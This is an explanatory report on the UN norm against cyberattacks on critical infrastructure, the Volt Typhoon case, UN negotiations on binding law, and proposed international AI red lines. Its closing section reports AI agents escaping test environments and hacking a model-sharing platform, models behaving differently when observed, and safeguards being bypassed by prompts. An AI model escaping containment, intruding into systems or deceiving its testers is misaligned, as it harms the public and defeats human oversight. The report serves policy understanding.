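# UN cyber norms on critical infrastructure and the proposed AI red lines

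## What did states promise not to do to each other's critical infrastructure?

The United Nations norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace are 11 voluntary commitments from 2015. Under one of them, states should not use cyber operations to damage or disrupt each other's critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals and telecommunications. UN documents use the term ICT (information and communications technologies) where most people say cyber. Since 2024, scientists and campaigners have separately proposed international "red lines" for artificial intelligence, some of which would prohibit AI systems that can carry out such attacks. How much those proposals would add depends partly on what states have already promised.

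The norms came from a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small UN group in which officials from selected states study a problem and report by consensus. The General Assembly has set up six such groups on ICT security since 2003. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a history for the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the fourth group's negotiations, in 2014 and 2015, the most influential. That group's experts came from 20 states, including China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set out the norms in the *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (United Nations, 2015). The General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote in resolution 70/237 and called on all member states to be guided by it.

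An Open-ended Working Group (OEWG) discusses the same issues, but every member state may take part. The first ran from 2019 to 2021 and the second from 2021 to 2025. A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, took over in 2026.

### How a norm differs from law

A voluntary norm is an agreed expectation about how states should behave. Binding law consists of treaties and customary international law, the rules that arise from what states do because they believe the law requires it. *International Law and Cyberspace* (Visek, 2024), a lecture by a senior US State Department lawyer, explains how a victim's options after a breach depend on which kind of rule was broken. If a state breaks a legal rule, it is responsible for the breach, and the victim may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. If a state breaks only a norm, the victim can retaliate only with unfriendly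 acts that are lawful anyway, such as imposing sanctions or expelling a diplomat.

In the 2015 United Nations report, the experts distinguished norms from international law by using "should" in the norms chapter and "must" in the chapter on international law. For example, states "must" not use proxies to commit wrongful acts. The experts also stated that they did not intend the norms to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows, a reservation that matters a good deal for the infrastructure norm.

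### The infrastructure norm, phrase by phrase

The norm takes its number, 13(f), from its place in the report. It is a single sentence with several conditions packed into it.

The phrase "conduct or knowingly support" covers operations by a state's own agencies, such as a military hacking unit, and help a government knowingly gives to others, such as money or tools for a criminal group. It does not cover hackers who act without state backing, or help from a government that did not know what it was helping. It probably does not cover merely tolerating hackers either, since a different norm deals with that. The experts did not define "support".

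The next condition is that the activity be "contrary to its obligations under international law". An operation therefore counts only if it is already unlawful for the state that conducts or supports it. States have not settled which operations are unlawful, as Visek shows from the public statements of more than thirty of them. Costa Rica would probably treat permanently disabling a power grid's control systems as a use of force. Canada says it would be an unlawful intervention for a state to disrupt a gas pipeline to change another state's position in energy negotiations. Japan says an operation that causes a loss of function at a hospital may violate sovereignty, but the United Kingdom does not recognise a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace. The condition excludes lawful self-defence, lawful countermeasures, and any operation whose effects are too slight to break a rule. The experts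 omitted this condition from the summary at the front of their report, so anyone who reads only the summary will think the promise is much broader than it is.

"Intentionally damages" covers deliberate harm to a system and excludes accidents. "Otherwise impairs" extends the norm to attacks that disrupt a service without breaking anything, such as encrypting a hospital's records so that doctors cannot treat patients. The impairment must affect the infrastructure's ability to serve the public, so the norm does not cover spying that leaves the service running. It is less clear whether "intentionally" also applies to "impairs". For example, a state might release self-spreading malware against one target and accidentally knock out hospitals in a third country. This would not breach the norm if "intentionally" applies to both verbs, but it might if the word applies only to "damages" and the act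 was also unlawful. The experts who revisited the norm in 2021 repeated the wording without resolving the ambiguity. "Knowingly" and "intentionally" also describe a human state of mind, so they are harder to apply when AI agents carry out an operation.

The 2015 experts did not list what counts as critical infrastructure. The sixth GGE, with experts from 25 states, addressed the question in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), which added what the group called a "layer of understanding" to each norm. Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. The experts gave as examples health care, energy, power generation, water and sanitation, education, finance, transport, telecommunications and elections, along with the technical systems that keep the internet running across borders. They added that a sector's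 absence from the list does not make it an acceptable target.

Letting each state decide which infrastructure is critical creates a problem that this last caution does not fully solve. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study from a European technology-policy think tank, notes that German law designates only some hospitals as critical infrastructure. On a literal reading, a state could disable a small, undesignated German hospital without violating the norm, although patients might die. Many states do not publish their designations, so an attacker may not know whether a target is on the list. An attacker who wants to comply can assume that every hospital and waterworks is critical, but one who does not can use the uncertainty as an excuse.

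### Does the norm forbid anything new?

Pawlak and Géry (2024), in *Why the World Needs a New Cyber Treaty for Critical Infrastructure*, object that the norm protects less than the law already does. An operation breaches the norm only if it is unlawful and also has the specified effects, so the norm leaves out many unlawful operations, such as a coercive attack on a factory that nobody considers critical. An early commentary, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, similarly questions what a promise not to attack critical infrastructure clarifies, however welcome it sounds, when each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical.

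It is hard to deny that the norm's wording is circular. A defender has to argue that the norm serves some purpose other than prohibition, and there are two reasonable candidates. One is that it identifies a class of targets. Legal analysis of an operation under international law depends mostly on how serious its effects are, and in 2024 Visek still listed as an open question whether a target's designation as critical changes that analysis at all. The norm gives a power grid special status either way.

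The norm also gives states a shared expectation while they continue to disagree about the law. The African Union regards any unauthorised access by a state to another's systems as unlawful, while the United Kingdom applies a test closer to coercion. The General Assembly nevertheless called on all states to be guided by the same norm, and Kastelic found no state on record as explicitly opposing the norms. The 2015 experts had this use in mind when they wrote that norms let the international community "assess the activities and intentions of States".

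This defence is limited, because a government accused of breaching 13(f) can reply that its operation was lawful. The dispute then returns to the unsettled law that the norm was supposed to avoid. The norm is most useful in flagrant cases, where nobody would seriously defend the operation's legality.

### Peacetime and war

Norm 13(f) has no peacetime condition, although some commentators treat it as a rule for peacetime. Pawlak and Géry discuss it in a passage on what states may do "in peacetime", and Interface, in a table of existing frameworks, lists the UN norms under "strategic competition" rather than armed conflict. This reading is understandable, since the experts wanted the norms to help prevent conflict. But states have discussed the norm with war in mind. Kastelic records that in the second OEWG's debates on protecting infrastructure, many states named cyber operations during armed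 conflict among the gravest threats.

Once an armed conflict begins, it is governed by international humanitarian law, also called the law of war. The 2015 UN report listed four of its principles without naming the law itself: humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. Distinction means that fighters must direct attacks only at military targets, and proportionality means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. The UN experts' 2021 report named this body of law, specified that it applies only in armed conflict, and asked for further study of how and when its principles apply to ICT.

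Because 13(f) covers only attacks that violate international law, these binding rules largely determine what it prohibits in wartime. A power station that supplies an air-defence base may be a lawful target in war, and a lawful cyberattack on it would not breach 13(f). An attack that shuts down a civilian hospital would very likely breach both the norm and the law of war. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, told a UN working group that some of the norms at least partly reflect existing legal obligations, especially for operations during armed conflict.

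### The companion norms

Three other norms deal with what states should do about attacks they do not carry out themselves.

Under norm 13(c), states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. The 2021 experts expect a government that learns of such an act, or is notified of it in good faith, to take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end it. They do not expect it to monitor everything on its networks. If it lacks the means to act, it may ask other states or private companies for help. The experts cautioned that an attack from a country's territory does not by itself make that country responsible. Visek applies the norm to ransomware, criminal software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, and accuses Russia of letting ransomware gangs operate with impunity. States dispute whether the norm's expectation, often called due diligence,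 is also a legal duty.

Norm 13(g) concerns defence at home: states should take appropriate measures to protect their own critical infrastructure. The choice of measures is theirs.

Under norm 13(h), a state should respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure, or asks for malicious activity coming from the responding state's territory to be curbed. The 2021 experts said the responding state should offer whatever help is reasonably available, with no guarantee of success. They also suggested standard templates so that requests reach the right office with the right details. The wording of 13(h) is broader than that of 13(c) or 13(f) in that it refers to "malicious" acts rather than unlawful ones, so a government can ask for help against a criminal gang without first showing that any state broke international law. The circularity objection does not apply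 to 13(g) or 13(h), because they call for states to act.

### What the wider membership added

Experts from only 20 states wrote the 2015 norms, which was a weakness because most UN members had no seat in the group. The first OEWG on ICT security was open to every state, and in March 2021 it adopted by consensus the United Nations' *Report of the Open-ended Working Group on Developments in the Field* (2021). In it, states again recommended the infrastructure norm in almost identical words, including the condition about international law. They also reaffirmed that norms do not replace or alter states' binding obligations, and described the harm from attacks on essential services as potentially "devastating".

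This changed little in substance, and the sixth GGE supplied the detailed guidance two months later. But the norm now had broader support, because governments with no expert in the 2015 group had joined a consensus on its text. According to Kastelic, Cuba and Iran were among those in the second OEWG who still questioned whether the original process had been inclusive enough.

### A test case: Volt Typhoon

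In May 2023 the United States and its partners disclosed a hacking campaign by a group they call Volt Typhoon and attributed it to the Chinese state. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a fuller account, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries.

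According to that account, the hackers had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam. They typically got in through flaws in internet-facing equipment such as routers and firewalls. They then stole administrators' credentials and copied the database that holds a network's usernames and scrambled passwords, probably to crack the passwords elsewhere. They mostly used administrative tools already on the victims' machines instead of malware, to avoid detection. They kept access to some networks for at least five years.

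Once inside, the hackers did little except study the network and renew their stolen credentials. In one case they reached an industrial control system and could have moved to a second. The US agencies concluded with high confidence that this was pre-positioning, or preparation to disrupt physical services in a future crisis or war, rather than ordinary espionage.

If the attribution is right, China conducted or knowingly supported the campaign. But 13(f) covers activity that damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public, and the agencies describe access followed by minimal activity, with no damage or interruption of service. The water kept running, though a utility with an intruder in its control system has arguably already lost something. On its wording, pre-positioning alone does not breach 13(f), although shutting off the water would if the act were also unlawful.

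The law does not close the gap either, at least for most governments. Visek finds that many states do not regard an intrusion with little or no effect as unlawful in itself, though the African Union does. Even if the African Union's view prevailed, the norm would still not cover Volt Typhoon, because there would be no damage or impairment. Pawlak and Géry describe this situation, in which the norm protects less than the law might.

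Interface argues for a stricter standard, under which pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure is irresponsible even before any damage occurs and may amount to an unlawful threat of force. One reason it gives is that criminals or other states may find and use the foothold the first intruder leaves in place. Interface is proposing how states should judge such operations, not interpreting 13(f). Pre-positioning is also hard to prove, because the same access can be used for espionage and later for sabotage. The Record's *Defining espionage vs. pre-positioning for attacks is key to battling state actors* reports that a week after the 2024 disclosure, Anne Neuberger, the White House's top cyber official, called for more clarity on the distinction between espionage and pre-positioning.

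States may have reasons to leave the line vague. Lawfare describes pre-positioning as something states do when they think they can get away with it. Interface lists Volt Typhoon alongside malware placed in the Russian power grid for use if Russia interfered in an election.

Other language in the UN texts is weaker than norm 13(f) but gives a state more grounds to object to pre-positioning. Under norm 13(a), states should cooperate to prevent practices that "may pose threats to international peace and security", and in their 2021 report the UN experts encouraged states to refrain from ICT activities that can threaten the peace. The experts also wanted governments to review any operation of their own that "may impact" another state's critical infrastructure, which would cover an intrusion well before anyone used it.

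## Why is the promise still voluntary, and who wants binding law?

In July 2025, at the second OEWG's last session, the United States raised pre-positioning in critical infrastructure, which it accuses China of in the Volt Typhoon case. According to *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, an account of the negotiations by the policy observatory Digital Watch, the group's final report left the subject out because states could not agree on it. The OEWG worked by consensus, so any state could block text it opposed.

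The same rule largely explains why the infrastructure norm is still voluntary. Russia, China and Cuba want binding law. The EU and South Korea think existing law is adequate, Israel opposes a new instrument, and the Pacific island states say it is too early for one. Neither side can outvote the other, so the voluntary norm stays in place by default.

### What the 2025 report settled

The UN OEWG (2025) adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. States reaffirmed the 11 norms and agreed on the design of a permanent forum. They also agreed to keep discussing most of the questions that divided them.

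The main dispute over norms was whether to write new ones. France, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands wanted to delete draft paragraphs on new norms. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), a record of one day's debate, quotes the US complaint that the draft put "undue emphasis on the elaboration of new norms". Russia thought the draft put too much emphasis on implementing existing norms, and Iran warned that deleting the paragraphs would upset the text's balance.

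In the compromise, paragraph 36(d), states reaffirm that "additional norms could continue to be developed over time" and conclude that this work can go on in parallel with implementation. The paragraph belongs to a list that states introduced as proposals with "varying levels of support", so it is less of a win for Russia and Iran than it appears. An earlier draft had recommended compiling and circulating the proposed new norms, but the final recommendations omit this step.

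States did not finish the Voluntary Checklist of Practical Actions either. The OEWG drafted it in 2024 to show governments how they could carry out each norm. Under the chair's 2025 draft, states would have adopted the checklist, but Russia and Iran objected that states had not fully discussed it. Under the final report, states are to keep "discussing and updating" the checklist with the aim of finalising it.

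In paragraph 43(e), states noted the possibility of additional binding obligations "if appropriate". They also "discussed the need to consider" whether existing law has gaps and whether to develop new obligations. The paragraph commits no state to negotiate, but treaty supporters can cite it when others say the subject is closed.

The report also lacks a clear statement that international humanitarian law, the law of war, applies to cyber operations in armed conflict. Dozens of states asked for one, while China, Cuba, Iran, Russia and others said there was no agreement on the point. Humanitarian law does appear twice in the report, once in a passage quoted from the 2021 experts and once in a list of topics on which states had expressed views. Nowhere do states affirm in their own words that it applies. In July 2026 Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, called the loss of explicit language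 "especially regrettable", as the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) records. (The UN makes these transcripts with speech recognition, so their wording is approximate.)

The omission matters for the infrastructure norm, because doubt about the law of war becomes doubt about what the norm prohibits in wartime.

Cuba explained at the same meeting that it objects because it fears that applying humanitarian law automatically would make a cyberattack equivalent to a military attack, so that the victim could claim self-defence. But the right of self-defence comes from the UN Charter. Humanitarian law limits how the parties fight once a conflict exists, whoever started it. Ireland made much the same reply. China has a stronger concern, which is that technology companies now take part in conflicts, making it difficult to tell civilians from combatants.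 That seems a better reason to work out how humanitarian law applies to cyberattacks than to exclude them from it.

### How the Global Mechanism works

The Global Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary on 20–24 July, chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador. It meets for two weeks a year, one for the plenary and one for two thematic groups. One group deals with specific security challenges and the other with capacity-building, which means helping states acquire the staff, skills and institutions they lack. Both can send draft recommendations to the plenary. A review conference every five years decides which groups continue.

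Decisions require consensus, so any state can block a treaty, a new norm or a checklist. The rule also protects small states from having commitments imposed on them. Many delegations defended it in March, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security advances work, shifts focus to implementation*.

The chair of the OEWG originally proposed an additional thematic group on international law. The African Group supported it, but the United States objected that some states planned to use it to push for new binding obligations. The EU and Australia objected that separating law from the other topics would make the work less coherent. The proposal failed, and the first group now has to cover law along with nearly everything else. That group takes up emerging threats to critical infrastructure and is due to meet on 7–11 December 2026. South Africa has asked it to discuss norms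 13(f), (g) and (h) together, and Switzerland's group of 33 states wants it to work through realistic scenarios of attacks on hospitals, water systems and energy networks, in peace and in war.

The veto also affects who may attend. Organisations with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council can register to take part. Others can apply, but any state can object to them without giving a reason. The chair then consults, and only consensus can lift the objection. A group of 42 states had wanted objections to be explained in writing and, as a last resort, settled by majority vote.

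Objections kept some outside organisations out of the July plenary. A joint statement of 17 July 2026, published by the digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital (2026), called the number of objections "unprecedented". The United Kingdom regretted that the excluded experts included University of Exeter scholars who had helped write a handbook for governments on forming a position on cyber law. Many governments say they lack this kind of expertise.

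### What states asked for in July 2026

Most states that spoke on norms at the plenary put implementation first, but their reasons differ.

In its official *EU Statement* (EEAS, 2026), the EU committed itself to "full and effective implementation" of the existing framework. It had also circulated a paper listing the laws and institutions it uses to carry out each norm. In the debate on law, it said existing international law is fit for purpose. South Korea also said existing law is sufficient and that states should focus on clarifying and applying it.

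Israel argued that adding norms makes little sense while some states flout the existing ones. It also said treaty talks would waste diplomatic effort without broad agreement on key concepts. Israel warned against assuming that rules made for the physical world apply to cyberspace. Russia also says existing law does not fully or automatically apply to the digital world, but it concludes that states need a treaty.

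Members of the Pacific Islands Forum want help carrying out the existing norms and understanding existing law before anyone asks them whether that law has gaps. Kiribati, for example, sent three people to the plenary, who between them handle the country's cybersecurity policy, incident response and legal work. Its delegates had already spent three years negotiating the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which took up nearly all their capacity. Kiribati said its own networks were no better defended afterward. It described its position on new binding rules as a matter of "sequence", not opposition.

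The United Kingdom said states have the right to use cyber capabilities within the limits of international law. It also said the forum should now address the harder questions of how particular rules apply. Its statement on law did not mention a treaty. The United States had backed implementation a year earlier, when it opposed both the draft language on new norms and the separate group on law.

Russia wants to turn the voluntary norms into legal obligations, so that all states have to comply and disputes over interpretation end. It has proposed a UN Convention on International Information Security, which China called a very good basis for discussion. The Russian association NAMIB also says in its report of the session, *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), that the delegation particularly emphasized legally binding agreements. Cuba wants a broad treaty with permanent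 monitoring and regards voluntary norms as an intermediate step.

Iran asked for the chair to compile states' proposals for new voluntary norms into a draft, and for states to negotiate that draft alongside the checklist. It complained that work on implementation has moved ahead while work on new norms has no process, although paragraph 36(d) allows the two to run in parallel. It also said that states cannot put off the question of binding obligations indefinitely.

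Some governments are in neither camp. Brazil sees no conflict between applying existing law and eventually adding to it, and said the forum has room for both implementation and new norms if there is consensus. Cameroon and Malawi would consider binding rules if states first showed that existing law has gaps.

### Do rising attacks show that voluntary norms have failed?

According to the United Nations transcript of the debate on norms, Cuba argued for binding law, citing the yearly increase in cyberattacks and the militarisation of cyberspace as evidence that voluntary norms are not enough on their own. Ukraine replied that the UN Charter is legally binding and that Russia has breached it anyway.

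Cuba's statistics do not establish much. Criminals carry out many cyberattacks, and neither a norm nor a treaty on state conduct binds them directly. Even for attacks by states, nobody knows how many there would have been without the norms.

Ukraine's answer shows that binding law does not guarantee compliance, but not that it is useless. Binding law lets states take countermeasures when it is breached, which a norm alone does not. Ukraine also seems to value legal consequences, since it cited the International Criminal Court's steps against Russian officials.

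There is little independent evidence on whether states have kept the infrastructure norm. At the plenary, states mostly traded accusations. Ukraine said Russian cyberattacks had hit its energy, telecommunications and transport systems, partly to amplify the effects of missile and drone strikes. Russia denied this and accused Ukraine of supporting attacks on Russian civilian infrastructure. Iran accused the United States and Israel of similar conduct, and Israel called the Iranian claims ridiculous. Cuba noted that no impartial international body determines where attacks come from.

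The ICRC, a more neutral witness, told the plenary that cyber operations in recent armed conflicts had caused power cuts, disrupted water supplies and affected medical facilities. But it did not name the attackers, so its account cannot show whether any state breached 13(f).

Compliance is easier to observe for the norms that ask states to do something. Under 13(g), the norm on protecting one's own infrastructure, Ghana has designated 13 critical sectors, and a new Canadian law requires designated operators to report incidents within 72 hours. Under 13(h), the norm on helping other states, Tonga reported that partners came to its aid quickly after ransomware encrypted its national health information system in 2025. These are governments' own accounts of actions they have good reason to publicise. Restraint under 13(f) is almost impossible to observe, because an attack that a government decided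 against leaves no record. Vanuatu asked the plenary how states would know whether they were keeping their commitments, and nobody had a good answer for 13(f).

### What would a treaty change?

A treaty that made the infrastructure norm binding in its current wording would change very little, because the norm covers only operations that are already unlawful. Russia's plan to make the norms binding would matter more for 13(g) and 13(h), under which governments should take steps that the law may not otherwise require.

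Russia and Iran both cite the cybercrime convention as proof that existing law is inadequate and that states can agree on new treaties. Russia says 78 countries have signed it since October 2025. The convention is a limited precedent because, by Russia's own description, it is a tool against hackers and online fraudsters, whereas the infrastructure norm concerns what governments do to each other. In the 2025 negotiations, Russia, Iran and Cuba also insisted that cybercrime was separate from international security and belonged in other forums. The convention does show that states can finish a treaty on a digital subject, though Kiribati's experience shows that doing so can burden a small government.

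Russia wants a treaty that would end disagreements over compliance. Such a treaty would need some way to check what states do, yet Russia rejects even a voluntary checklist if it becomes a way for states to report to one another. Cuba's call for permanent monitoring is more consistent, though Russia seems unlikely to agree to it.

In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Pawlak and Géry argue for a treaty on critical infrastructure alone. This seems more promising than a general convention, because almost every government says it wants hospitals and power grids protected. They also argue that the current norm protects less than existing law does. A treaty could fix this, but its drafters would have to prohibit attacks on certain targets outright, dropping the norm's condition that an operation must already be unlawful.

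Some governments have asked for something close to that. Pakistan told the plenary that healthcare, energy and water should be "strictly off-limits during peace and conflict". China proposed refining the norms so that states should not use cyber means to damage one another's critical infrastructure, without repeating 13(f)'s condition that the activity be unlawful. If China omitted this deliberately, its proposal would be stricter than 13(f). It would still not clearly cover pre-positioning, since its wording refers to damage and stealing key data.

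States that want to keep their lawful options in wartime would resist an outright ban. A ban would also need to specify which infrastructure it protects. Each state now decides that for itself, and in 2025 Russia opposed even naming sectors such as healthcare, energy and finance in the final report.

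## What would the proposed AI red lines forbid, and how do they differ from the UN norm?

An AI red line is an international prohibition on a specific use of AI, or on a specific behaviour or capability of AI systems. The proposed red lines would mostly restrict the companies that build AI systems, and would apply before any attack took place, whereas even an outright ban on attacking hospitals and power grids would restrict only states. Although they share a name, the proposed red lines that bear on infrastructure vary in their wording.

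### What the proposals say about cyberattacks

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior AI scientists from China and the West. In March 2024 they agreed on five red lines in Beijing, published as the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The red line on cyberattacks is that "No AI system should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. It does not mention infrastructure, though a long power cut would surely count as equivalent harm. The words "able to" make the rule strict, because a system that has this ability crosses the line even if nobody ever uses it. The word "autonomously" makes the rule narrower, because a system that helps a human hacker at every step would still be allowed.

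The computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues discuss a broader line in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, which would forbid AI systems from breaking into computer systems without authorisation. This line has no threshold of harm, so it would cover an AI system that carried out a quiet intrusion like Volt Typhoon's, which the UN norm does not cover. Russell and his colleagues offer it as an example and do not argue for putting it into law.

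The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The Call, a few paragraphs long, lists dangers such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment and refers to security in general terms, but does not mention cyberattacks or critical infrastructure.

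The cyber example appears only in supporting material, a list of questions and answers on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website. The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, suggest prohibiting "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself.) They would include at least these cases:

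- large-scale social engineering, meaning attacks that trick people into giving up their passwords, if AI makes it easy for novices
- attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure that an AI system carries out from start to finish
- finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them

The organisers say that the campaign does not endorse any specific red line and that their answers may not reflect every signatory's view. It would therefore be wrong to cite the 300 signatories as supporters of a ban on AI that can attack infrastructure.

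The organisers do not define "uncontrolled", but the natural reading is that a developer may not publish such an agent for anyone to download, or sell it without checking the buyers. Under that reading, a company could supply the agent only to vetted security teams, and a military could build one for its own use, but the IDAIS wording would forbid both.

### AI that runs infrastructure

A separate proposal, easily confused with these, would stop operators from letting AI run a power grid or water system without human oversight. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, lists such unsupervised control among unacceptable uses of AI, alongside social scoring and lethal autonomous weapons.

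The proposal also came up in London in December 2025, when 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines behind closed doors. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report on the session, has separate chapters on cyber-offensive capabilities and on AI control of infrastructure. The red line discussed for infrastructure would let an AI system recommend an action but never execute it without a human. One reason was that people can manipulate language models into ignoring their safeguards, so anyone who did this to a model in charge of a grid might gain covert control of it. The participants also recognized that governments might refuse, since a country that is slow to automate its infrastructure could suffer economically.

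This rule would bind a utility, which could break it even if no attack occurred. It would not cover an AI system that attacks the utility from outside. The London experts called AI systems built to plan and carry out cyberattacks an unacceptable risk, but the red lines recorded in the cyber chapter only restrict AI access to sensitive data and infrastructure, and hidden communication between AI systems.

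### How the red lines compare with the norm

The table compares norm 13(f) with the IDAIS line on cyberattacks and the example on the Global Call's website.

| | Infrastructure norm | AI red lines on cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | States | Mainly AI developers, through national laws that states would agree to pass |
| What it forbids | An act: damaging or impairing critical infrastructure, where international law already forbids it | A capability (IDAIS) or an uncontrolled release (Global Call website) |
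| Whether intent matters | Yes for damage, unclear for impairment | No for a capability, unclear for a release such as an accidental leak |
| Non-state actors | Only through a state that knowingly supports them | Companies directly; criminals indirectly, by keeping the tools from them |
| How to verify a breach | States attribute attacks themselves, after the event | Tests and audits before release, perhaps by an international body |
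| What follows from a breach | Protests and sanctions, plus countermeasures, since the act is also unlawful | Proposals include fines, a halt to deployment and loss of market access |

The last two rows of the right-hand column describe intentions, since the red lines are still proposals. The IDAIS scientists want governments to register the most powerful models and training runs. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross a red line, and countries whose rules fell short in an international audit would lose access to global markets. The Global Call's organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators with powers to license and punish, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

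The rules differ in whether they cover a recent incident. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN norm does not apply, because there is no sign that a state was behind the hack. Russell's line against breaking into computer systems clearly covers it. The IDAIS line applies only if the agents could have caused serious losses. OpenAI did not release the agents, so the Global Call's example may not apply unless an escape counts as an uncontrolled release.

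### Can a rule separate attack from defence?

Attackers and defenders use the same skills. A water company's security team wants to find the flaws in its control systems before an intruder does, and the best test is often a realistic attack. An AI system that can run this test could also carry out a real attack. Read literally, the IDAIS red line would deny defenders such systems too.

Controlling access seems better than banning the skill, and at least one company already does this. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two Anthropic products that share the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. This roughly fits the Global Call's example, which targets only uncontrolled release. But the limit is voluntary, so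 Anthropic can loosen it at any time, and it does not bind competitors. The "morally binding" accord that AI executives signed after a White House meeting in September 2026, reported in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026), is also voluntary.

Governments can impose limits as well. In June 2026 a US export-control decision led Anthropic to switch off two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that all users lost access, including those in the United States. A state can evidently get a model shut down quickly when one company runs it on its own servers.

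Companies cannot restrict access to open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that these models trail the best closed ones by about half a year in cybersecurity. If only the leading companies restrict access, they delay the spread of a dangerous capability by roughly that long. Defenders can use the time to fix flaws, though many hospitals and water utilities would struggle to do so in six months.

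The best argument for an international rule over company policies is that it would also cover developers of open-weight models. The rule would have to apply before a model is published, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. China would also have to take part, because the best open-weight models come from there. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, has signed the Global Call, which shows some interest there.

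### Can anyone define and check a red line?

The IDAIS scientists give no figure for "serious financial losses", and the Global Call's organisers do not explain how well defended a target must be. AI capabilities also improve gradually, so any cut-off will look arbitrary to whoever is just above it. The London participants raised this objection about self-improving AI systems, and it applies equally to hacking.

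The OECD essay proposes that regulators describe one case that is clearly acceptable and another that clearly is not, then use examples to narrow the grey area between them. For cyberattacks, a model that explains a published software flaw might be clearly acceptable, while one that shuts down a replica of a power company's network without human help would be clearly unacceptable. The resulting threshold would still be somewhat arbitrary, but so are most safety limits, and companies already set similar thresholds for themselves. The Global Call's organisers quote an OpenAI policy under which the company would "halt further development" of a model above a critical level of cyber capability until it had specified adequate safeguards.

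Checking compliance is harder. According to the OECD essay, developers of many current systems probably cannot prove that their models will never cross a line. Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough to predict everything they will do, and users keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards. Tests can also mislead, because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. The IDAIS scientists anticipated this with a separate red line against systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines.

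One reply is that regulators should set the standard anyway, as they do for nuclear plants, and leave developers to work out how to meet it. Applied strictly, this standard would probably keep today's most capable models off the market, and few governments seem ready for that. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue instead for constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, which outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the required tests and vetted its customers, even if nobody can guarantee how the model will behave. Such audits would provide less assurance than proof of the model's behavior, but more than exists for the infrastructure norm, where even the attacker's identity is often disputed.

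Government programmes are a bigger gap. The London participants expected states and AI companies to claim national security exemptions, and a military is unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine its cyber agents. A red line with that exemption would not cover many of the actors the UN norm is meant to restrain.

### Where governments are discussing red lines

The campaign has put much of its hope in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 member states and to companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Egriselda López, the chair of the Global Mechanism, co-chaired the Dialogue with Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations before the meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked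 safety first.

The Global Call's organisers had wanted the Dialogue to set out clear red lines in an outcome document. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by the digital-rights group Global Partners, also asked the co-chairs to include red lines in the official outcomes, but its list covers human rights abuses such as mass surveillance and omits cyberattacks. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the meeting to announce initiatives on other subjects, including child safety, capacity-building and the environment. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate does not extend beyond that session.

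Political support grew in September 2026. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, then called for mandatory testing before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also want UN members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. These thresholds differ from red lines because crossing one would lead to a meeting rather than break a prohibition. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the call.

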